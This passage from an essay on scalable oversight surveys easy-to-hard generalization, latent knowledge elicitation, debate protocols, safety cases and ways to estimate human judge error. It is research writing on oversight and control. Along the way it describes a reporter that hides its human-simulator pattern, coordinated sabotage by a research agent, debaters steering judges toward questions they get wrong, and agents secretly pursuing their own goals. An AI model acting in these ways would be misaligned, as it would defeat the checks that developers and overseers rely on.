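Settling this requires knowing how often a student trained on correct labels makes the same mistakes as the weak supervisor. The rough figures from that discussion allow a guess. On the earlier estimate, this student would be wrong on 28% of all questions. Suppose it was wrong on a tenth of the questions that the supervisor got right, as the student trained on weak labels was. Those errors would make up 6% of all questions, and the other 22% would fall among the 40% that the supervisor got wrong. The student would then share 55% of the supervisor's mistakes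 without having seen them, compared with 70% for the student that learned from them.

The second participant also pointed out that models of similar size made very similar predictions. They would agree about as often if they had learned from correct labels, so their agreement is not evidence of copying. Larger students shared fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, but partly because they made fewer mistakes overall.

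The experiments with artificial errors are better evidence, because the researchers controlled which labels were wrong. A student is unlikely to reverse its answers to long questions unless it learns to do so from the labels. When errors are this easy to predict, copying them can account for nearly all of the lost performance. It probably accounts for much less when the labels come from a smaller language model. Human errors could resemble either case, depending on how well the student can predict them.

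### Leaving out the hard tasks

Developers could instead train the student only on tasks that people can judge, and rely on it to extend what it learns to harder ones. If they leave out the 100 hard tasks, only 27 of the remaining 900 labels are wrong, and no large group of tasks has mostly wrong labels. Researchers have tested this kind of extension, called easy-to-hard generalization, with mixed results.

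Burns and colleagues trained models on the correct first moves of easy chess puzzles. The puzzles are rated for difficulty based on how often people solve them, and the maximum rating in the training data ranged from 800 to 1300. The models improved on average over the whole test set, and often on puzzles rated 1500 or higher. But on puzzles rated 2000 or higher, they did about as well as before training or slightly worse. Wrong labels can't explain this lack of improvement, because all the labels were correct. The ratings are an imperfect guide to how hard the task was for the models, because they cover the whole solution and the models had to find only the first move.

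Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found much better results on questions in science, mathematics and general knowledge. They compared three versions of a model on hard questions: one that learned from easy examples, one that learned from hard examples and one that had no examples. Their measure was

supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

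If a model scores 50% with no examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples have recovered 80% of the gap between no examples and hard ones. In most of Hase and colleagues' experiments, easy examples recovered 70% to 100% of this gap, sometimes with only ten examples in the prompt. They think the examples drew out knowledge the models already had, and that this works in much the same way for easy and hard questions.

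They also tested what happens when hard examples have more labelling errors than easy ones. With 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels wrong, the model did better on hard questions after learning from the easy examples than after learning from the hard ones. The reviewer gets 3% of the easy labels and 70% of the hard labels wrong, so the case for leaving out her hard tasks looks even stronger.

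The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty between the examples and the test questions grew. On university-level science and mathematics questions, examples from eighth-grade science recovered 74% of the gap and examples from third-grade science recovered 57%. These results are still impressive, but university questions have known answers. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to questions that people can't label reliably even with enormous effort, such as unsolved scientific problems. They also couldn't rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions before.

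A later study was less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used the recorded answers of thousands of language models to rate the difficulty of every question in six datasets. They assumed that a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

which is one half when ability and difficulty are equal. They then sorted each dataset into ten groups by difficulty and fine-tuned models on one group at a time. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the gap grew, and some models ended up worse on distant groups than they had been before training. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, a model trained on the easiest group did well on the neighbouring ones but quickly got worse in the harder half.

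The two studies disagree partly because they define difficulty differently. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures, such as school grade, while Kordi and colleagues used how well models did on the questions. Kordi and colleagues found little correlation between the two kinds of measure, so a set of questions that are hard for people will include many that are easy for models. On those, the model may only need to learn which task it is being asked to do. Most models probably don't know the answers to Kordi and colleagues' hardest group of questions, so no choice of easy examples could elicit them.

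The important tasks for human oversight are those that are hard for people but within the model's ability, so Hase's definition is more relevant. Still, both the chess experiment and Kordi's show that training on correct labels for easy tasks can make a model worse at hard ones. Kordi's models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, but the pattern was similar across the sizes tested.

### Which tasks can people judge?

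To leave out the hard tasks, a developer first has to identify them, and the usual signs of difficulty are poor guides. Hase and colleagues found only weak correlations among their measures of difficulty, which included school grade, expert ratings and question length. None of these directly measures whether a reviewer's verdict would be right. For example, a question about a short program may look easy even though the program contains a flaw that no reviewer would notice.

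Another option is to keep only the labels the supervisor is most confident about. Burns and colleagues tried this, keeping the 5% to 20% of labels in each class that the weak model was most confident about. It helped when only about 60% of the weak model's labels were correct, but no longer helped when 70% to 80% were. The weak models' confidence was typically a good guide to their accuracy, whereas people are often confident in their mistakes.

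Imperfect sorting would still help. Suppose the developer removes 80 of the 100 hard tasks but misses the other 20 because they look easy. If 70% of the labels on those 20 are wrong, the training set has 41 wrong labels out of 920, an error rate of 4.5%. Most of the labels on the remaining hard tasks are still wrong, but the student now gains much less by reversing them. To benefit at all, it could mistake no more than 8 of the 900 easy tasks for hard ones, compared with 42 before.

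The tasks that get past the developer may not be typical, though. If they get past because their difficulty is hidden, the reviewer is likely to miss it too, so more than 70% of her labels on them could be wrong. The tasks might also share a recognisable feature, such as a flaw that appears only in long-running programs, which would make the exception easier for the student to learn.

### Extending the truth to harder tasks

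Even if the developer sorts the tasks perfectly and the reviewer judges all the easy ones correctly, the student could learn to predict her verdicts, since they match the truth on these tasks. It could also learn something else that correlates with the truth on easy tasks.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) reported examples of this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. In one method, they trained a linear classifier on a language model's internal activations, using correct labels for simple statements about which of two numbers is larger. Like some of the other methods, this classifier sorted the political claims mentioned earlier by political leaning instead of accuracy.

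In another test, the model had to identify correct solutions to school mathematics problems. When the researchers added a character who agreed with a randomly chosen one of the two solutions, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points. The character's opinion was apparently a more prominent feature than the punctuation, which is worrying if the aim is to separate truth from opinion.

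The approach did better at spotting malicious computer commands. Given one safe and one malicious sequence, the classifier trained on number comparisons ranked them correctly 87% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 67% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter one. When nearly all the available example commands were safe, methods that learned from those examples reached at most 75%. Training on a separate easy task, number comparisons, avoided this problem because it didn't depend on the mix of safe and malicious commands.

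Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics with political value judgments that have no objectively correct answer. All the methods that worked without correct labels for the task itself produced answers with nearly as much confidence on the value judgments as on the mathematics. A developer therefore couldn't rely on a drop in the student's confidence to show where its knowledge ended. The tests used open models that had to answer without reasoning first and did not include full fine-tuning, so stronger methods may do better.

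There is also evidence that a model can represent the correct answer internally while giving a wrong one. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models (2023)* describes models that researchers fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear classifiers applied to the models' middle layers could usually recover the correct answers. A student that learns to predict a reviewer's mistakes might likewise retain the correct answer, but the developer would still need a way to extract it that works even on tasks nobody can check.

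Christiano and colleagues describe a possible test that doesn't require correct answers. Suppose some plans for protecting the diamond repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory. People notice this but don't realise that it can corrupt the camera. Under these plans, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to a successful defence, so it predicts that the diamond will look safe about half the time. A direct translator reports both probabilities and treats the events as unrelated.

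A human simulator bases its answers on the footage. When the diamond looks safe, the explanation must be tampering or a successful defence, which people consider equally likely. The simulator therefore reports each in about 25% of cases, but both together in only about 0.5%, because one explanation is enough to account for the footage. Unrelated events that each happened 25% of the time would coincide in about 6% of cases. Developers could penalise reporters whose answers show this strange pattern, which would favour the direct translator. However, Christiano and colleagues point out that a reporter could learn to simulate people and then adjust its answers to hide the pattern.

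Some people hope that training models on an ever wider range of tasks with automatic checks will also make them good at tasks that are hard to supervise. Models have improved at writing, even though no automatic check can tell whether an essay is good. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on writing and similar tasks explains this progress better than generalization from tasks with automatic checks, since people can judge writing well enough to provide useful feedback. They add that if people can't evaluate performance on a task, they can't directly measure how well a model has generalized to it.

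A failure could then go unnoticed for a long time. Canavan and colleagues give the example of a method for detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. The method could score well on every benchmark with known answers and still miss the real violations, and its developers might learn this only after serious harm occurred.

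## Can oversight tolerate a limited share of human errors, and can the limit be checked?

People who can't judge a long piece of AI work as a whole may still be able to judge small parts of it. A reviewer who can't follow a 10,000-line billing program may be able to say whether one function rounds amounts correctly. If every hard question could be split into parts this easy, people would make few mistakes in judging those parts.

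### Splitting a question and following one path

The parts form a tree in which the original question branches into sub-questions, and these branch again until they reach questions a person can answer directly, called leaves. With ten sub-questions at each step and six steps, the tree has a million leaves, far too many for people to answer.

Debate makes it unnecessary to answer every sub-question. One AI system, usually called Alice, defends an answer and says how it follows from the sub-questions. Another, Bob, picks the sub-question where Alice seems most likely to be wrong, and the debate continues there until it reaches a leaf. As the researcher Beth Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021), a false answer has at least one flaw somewhere in its tree. If a debater who is good at finding flaws ends up at a leaf without one, this is evidence that the whole tree is sound.

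Debate can need very little human time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob either accepts it or points to one wrong step. The judge reads Bob's choice and checks only that step. For a computation of s steps, this means reading at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps. But if a human judge gets that step wrong, the wrong side wins, because no other human answers can outweigh the mistake.

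Splitting a question also doesn't guarantee that the parts are easy. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw a single step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. In the debate experiments by Khan, Michael, Rahman and their colleagues, judges were still wrong in 12% to 30% of cases.

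### A safety case that depends on human input

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes what such an argument would need for an AI agent trained by debate. The agent does AI research in its developer's offline data centre. Each run might last 12 hours, replace one or two weeks of human work and produce something like a research paper. The developer resets the data centre after each run.

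The argument rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
2. Debaters who play this well give wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. The share stays small during deployment, because the developer keeps training the agent by debate.
4. An agent with so few errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

The last claim depends on how many bad actions it would take to cause serious harm. Suppose sabotaging a research project takes ten bad actions in a run of 1,000. If the agent errs independently on 0.1% of its actions, the chance of ten or more errors is about one in ten million. If it errs on 1%, the chance is about 54%. An agent that coordinated its errors could do more damage than this calculation suggests.

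The agent's answers are too hard to check, so they can't be used to test the second claim. UK AISI instead compares debate with an ideal procedure in which human judges answer questions about every path of argument and counterargument. That procedure would take too many resources to run, but a well-played debate should reach nearly the same result by following a single path. The result will be true only if the judges' answers are good enough, which is the sketch's "good human input" premise. This premise mainly concerns systematic errors.

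In practice, a model would stand in for the human judges most of the time and would have to imitate them accurately. This may be difficult, because *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that people and AI judges differ in whether debate corrects their mistakes.

The researchers expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish, and they conclude that the overall argument "is not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the more general criticism that safety cases for AI alignment are mostly attempts to justify a finished system, whereas engineers in established safety-critical industries use safety cases throughout a system's life. This criticism applies to human error too, because the questions that judges face can change whenever developers retrain the debaters.

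### Letting one debater overrule people

Geoffrey Irving, the Institute's chief scientist when the sketch appeared, tried to make debate less dependent on accurate judges. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, he assumes, as described earlier, that people are wrong on at most a share ε of the questions from a distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones.

Ordinary debate isn't safe under this premise, because the question that decides the debate may be one that people get wrong. Irving therefore adds a rule called "Bob rejection". Alice argues for a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Bob chooses a set of questions that makes up at most ε of μ, and whenever the debate reaches one of them, he can replace the human answer with any other answer.

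If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for the claim survives every possible change to an ε share of the answers. This protects against human error. Suppose Alice's claim is false and people are wrong on 1% of questions. If ε is 1%, Bob can correct exactly those answers. The debate then goes as it would with judges who never err, so Bob wins if debate works with such judges. This requires Bob, but not the developers, to know which answers are wrong.

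If the premises hold, a win for Alice therefore guarantees that the claim is true. A loss is much less informative, because Bob can also replace correct answers with wrong ones.

Suppose Alice claims that a drug works, which is true if at least 50 of 99 trials support it. People have to judge whether each trial supports the drug, and each of these questions makes up 0.05% of μ. With ε at 1%, Bob can overrule 20 answers. If 80 trials support the drug, at least 60 remain and Alice wins. If only 66 do, Bob can reduce the count to 46, so Alice loses even though the drug works. A mathematical proof that depends on every step is more vulnerable, because Bob can defeat it by overruling a single answer, unless Alice can support that step in another way.

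Bob's set of questions could be far too large to write down. Irving suggests representing it with a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff:

1. After the debaters receive the question, the developers save a copy of Bob's current state.
2. When they want to know whether a question is in the set, they ask Cliff, restoring the saved state each time so that earlier questions can't influence the answer.
3. They put a sample of questions from μ to Cliff to make sure that it doesn't reject too many.
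4. The debate goes ahead, and Bob can set the answer to any question that Cliff rejects.

Cliff must have worked out in advance which answers to reject, and Irving says this could be very hard. The sampling in the third step also checks only how often Bob overrules people, so the rate of human error remains an assumption.

### Which questions people are asked

The rule is incomplete until someone specifies μ. Irving contrasts a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, with the induced distribution, which can be very different. The induced distribution consists of the questions at the leaves once the debaters have learned to play well.

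Suppose people are wrong on 1% of natural questions, namely those that involve a term whose meaning shifts during an argument. In ordinary debate, training rewards a dishonest debater for steering towards such questions. If they come to make up 80% of the questions in trained debates, people will be wrong 80% of the time, even though they judge each kind of question as well as before. Training on human approval can concentrate errors in a similar way, but in debate the debaters select the questions as well as the arguments.

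The damage would be limited if debate couldn't make any kind of question much more common. Suppose no kind becomes more than B times as common as it was naturally. Then

share of wrong answers in debates ≤ B × ε

If ε is 1%, people are guaranteed to be right at least half the time if B is at most 50. In the example, B is 80, which exceeds that limit. Developers can observe the induced distribution by recording the debates, but they may not know the natural one, so they may be unable to calculate B.

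Irving's rule could help only if its limit applies to the same distribution on which the developers assume errors are rare. The table continues the example in which 80% of the questions in debates come from the bad 1%.

| Assumed share of human errors | Bob may overrule | What Bob can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of natural questions | 1% of natural questions | Correct every error, but also overrule 80% of the answers in debates |
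| 1% of natural questions | 1% of questions in debates | Correct only one in 80 of the wrong answers |
| 80% of questions in debates | 80% of questions in debates | Correct every error, but also overrule any 80% of the answers |

The middle combination is unsafe because most of the errors remain. The other two protect against false claims, but few true claims could survive so much overruling. Applying both limits to natural questions also means Alice no longer gains by steering debates towards the bad 1%, so training might stop rewarding her for it. If it did, the induced distribution would be less extreme.

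### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI alignment, asked in the comments how anyone could choose ε. Irving had said that assumptions about people should be verifiable by experiment, but Dai pointed out that many of the questions we most want people to answer have no known correct answers to check theirs against.

Irving replied that, in some cases, developers can get more accurate answers by spending more, for instance on larger teams with more expertise and time. If they also know μ, which he admits is hard, this gives them some idea of ε. Otherwise, they could choose ε by raising it until the system could no longer make progress on the intended work, such as AI safety research, and then lowering it slightly. Irving says this second option "isn't amazing".

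Choosing Bob's limit to keep useful work going would weaken the guarantee. If people are wrong on 5% of questions and useful work stops when Bob can overrule more than 3% of their answers, the developers will choose a limit below 3%. Bob will then be unable to correct all the errors, and a false claim can win.

Dai also worried that the rule might leave Alice with almost nothing to argue from. He compared the human judge to an oracle that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop, which no program can do in general. Suppose the debate is about one particular program, and μ gives equal weight to all programs up to, say, some fixed size. The oracle's answers about relevant programs are a tiny fraction of all its answers, so Bob can overrule them all without coming close to the limit. Alice can then win only if it can prove the claim without the oracle.

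Irving's reply did not address this analogy, but the analogy seems to me to raise a serious problem for rules based on natural questions. In the drug example, Bob could overrule only 20 answers because each question made up 0.05% of μ. If each made up 0.001%, which is still a large share for a question about one clinical trial, Bob could overrule all 99.

The objection depends on Bob choosing the set after seeing the question, as the procedure with Cliff allows. If Bob had to choose beforehand, it couldn't target the answers Alice needed, but it would have to foresee every question that people might get wrong. Limits on computing power might also help, because Bob could then use only sets with a short enough description. Irving expects that something meaningful would still hold in that case, but isn't confident.

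Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected that a single error share is too simple. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or working beyond their competence. Some of these mistakes are close to random, but manipulation can produce errors in a predictable direction.

### Arguments that survive a few wrong answers

Recent theory partly answers Dai's question about which arguments can tolerate errors. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) lets Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose a claim is true if most of the papers in a field support it, and Alice lists two thirds of them as supportive. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so Alice has misreported at least a sixth of the field's papers. These make up at least a quarter of her list, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of finding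 a misreported paper by picking from the list at random.

If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single mistake could reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. Bob can then win by pointing out that the result is this fragile. The rule seems reasonable for questions of judgment, where people should be suspicious of any conclusion that a single misjudged paper could overturn.

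When each sub-claim splits again, Bob's chances at each level are multiplied together. With five levels and a one-in-four chance at each, Bob finds a false leaf in at least one debate in 1,024, so about 3,000 debates would give a 95% chance of exposing a false claim. If each claim splits into 99 others, checking the whole tree would require judging about 9.5 billion leaves. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking for answers.

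Their work improves on *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), whose method underlies the safety-case sketch. That method addresses long arguments containing a flaw that neither debater can find. In both methods, a human answer settles the final question, and the mathematics is based on the assumption that this answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues point out that theories of this kind protect against an AI system that lies about what people would say, while defining truth by human judgments.

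*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) comes closer to allowing for human error. Its method uses a single AI system, so it needn't assume that one of two debaters is truthful. It requires a computation whose result stays the same if up to a share ε of the human answers change. If the AI system reports a wrong result, more than a share ε of the human answers it used must be false. If a checker compares n of those answers, chosen at random, with what people really say, the probability of finding no false ones is below (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1%, this bound is about 5% after 300 comparisons.

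The same property also protects the result against the judges' own mistakes, as long as these affect no more than ε of the answers. Chen and colleagues count this share only over the questions posed during the computation, so irrelevant questions can't dilute the errors, and Dai's objection about the few relevant answers no longer applies. But people then have to be reliable on those particular questions, which may be unlike any they have seen before.

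Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more tolerant of error by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This would remove scattered errors but not shared ones.

In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) reduce the work such checks require. They restore the AI system to a saved state before each question, much as Irving does with Cliff, so it doesn't remember earlier questions and can't adapt its answers to them. In their largest test, the checker needed about 76 answers from the judge, compared with 67 million to run the whole computation. The judge was a program that recognises handwritten digits, so the test doesn't measure human accuracy.

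### Checkers who make mistakes

Zhang and colleagues drop the assumption that human answers are correct by definition. In their method, a person runs a series of small checks on an AI system's claim and accepts it only if enough of them pass. For example, a conference organiser might test a claim that the schedule has no conflicts by picking one scheduling requirement at random and checking whether the schedule meets it. If there are 100 requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, a correctly performed check has at least a 1% chance of finding a conflict.

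Suppose a check exposes a false claim at least half the time, but the person makes a mistake on up to 5% of checks. A false claim then passes each check with a probability of at most 0.55, and passes eight checks in a row with a probability of at most 0.55⁸, or about 0.8%. Adding checks catches more false claims, but it also rejects more true ones, because a mistake can make a true claim fail. If the AI system always responds adequately, a true claim passes all eight checks with a probability of at least 0.95⁸, or about 66%.

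The limits have to hold for every claim and after any earlier exchange, however the AI system behaves, so an average error rate isn't enough. If the person always overlooks the flaw in one kind of false claim, claims of that kind will pass eight checks as easily as one. Zhang and colleagues leave the limits to be established for each application. This is feasible for schedules, but for a research argument, Dai's question about where the numbers would come from arises again.

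### Ways to estimate the share of errors

Estimating ε is simple with enough questions whose answers are known. If judges make no mistakes on 300 questions drawn at random from μ, developers can be 95% confident that ε is below 1%. They would need to repeat the test when retraining changed the questions in debates. Finding the answers is harder, and each way of doing so misses some errors.

Irving's suggestion of using panels with more resources works when extra time or expertise corrects the judges' mistakes. If ordinary judges disagree with a panel on 3% of yes-or-no questions and the panel is wrong on 2%, the judges' error rate could be anywhere from 1% to 5%, depending on how many mistakes the two groups share. If nobody knows the panel's error rate, the disagreement rate sets no upper limit on the judges' error rate. Confirmation bias, which Recchia and colleagues studied in people checking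 AI answers, could affect both groups.

Developers could also plant errors and count how many the judges catch. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI assistance. Suppose the judges catch 80 of 100 planted errors and find 40 real ones. If real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, there were about 50 real errors, and the judges missed about ten. If the judges catch only 40% of real errors, there were about 100, and they missed about 60. The exercise would give the same results in both cases. Real errors may well be harder to catch, because planted errors are limited to kinds that someone has thought of.

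Waiting for outcomes avoids this problem. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research completed after a model's training data ends, so that researchers have results that weren't in that data. Judges could assess the model's work on the same problems before seeing the results. The method covers only questions that later work has settled, and it may miss failures that appear only after the study ends.

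Where formal checking applies, it gives an immediate and reliable answer to compare with human judgments. Judges could assess thousands of mathematical proofs that a computer has already checked, including proofs too hard for them to follow. The safety-case sketch proposes such comparisons, along with trial debates, but warns that accuracy in mathematics may not carry over to fields without formal checks. For those fields, it suggests looking for known biases in the judges' answers, which would leave unknown biases undetected. It also leaves open what level of systematic error would be low enough.

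Combining these methods would reveal more errors than using any one alone. But some questions have no better judge, no later outcome and no formal check, and may involve mistakes that nobody thought to plant. Judges could be wrong on all of these questions, so to establish a 1% limit by measurement alone, developers would need known answers to at least 99% of the questions, weighted by how often they come up.

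### When few answers are wrong but the conclusion is

Developers increasingly want to use AI systems for alignment research itself, where judges may be biased towards optimism. Irving, who launched the alignment research organisation Resolution in 2026, has said that many organisations plan to use oversight methods like debate for automated safety research, and that "people love to be optimistic" about new safety schemes. Such optimism is a systematic error that could affect many of the questions in a debate about whether a system is safe.

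Bowkis and colleagues examine this use in detail, imagining that each generation of AI agents helps people assess whether the next is safe. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not secretly pursuing its own goals. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it.

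Splitting the assessment into parts would help only if the parts were easier to judge. One part might be to judge how relevant an experiment on a small model is to the agent that the developer wants to deploy. Experts may disagree about this, and a mistake would undermine any assessment that relied on the experiment. Bowkis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the parts of alignment research are easier to judge than the whole.

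The overall assessment could also fail even if the judge assesses each part accurately. Suppose ten papers each provide evidence that the next agent is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If these chances were independent, the probability that all ten were misleading would be one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems acquire their goals, and there is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that undermines them all, the probability is at least 5%. A judge who treated the papers as independent would be far too confident in the conclusion, even with a low ε on the individual questions.

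Existing debate methods mostly combine sub-claims by simple rules, such as requiring all of them to be true, and don't yet have a good way to combine probabilities that depend on one another. Human research has the same problem, but Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse when the agents doing most of the research are copies of one model, since they share training data and ways of reasoning. The agents might also produce so many papers that nobody could trace all the assumptions the papers shared. One proposed remedy is to have an agent periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could examine closely. Developers could test the condensed version by checking whether another agent can use it to predict the conclusions of the original papers.

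In most fields, researchers can tolerate mistakes like these because later experiments expose them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't safely rely on later experiments, since an overconfident assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake.
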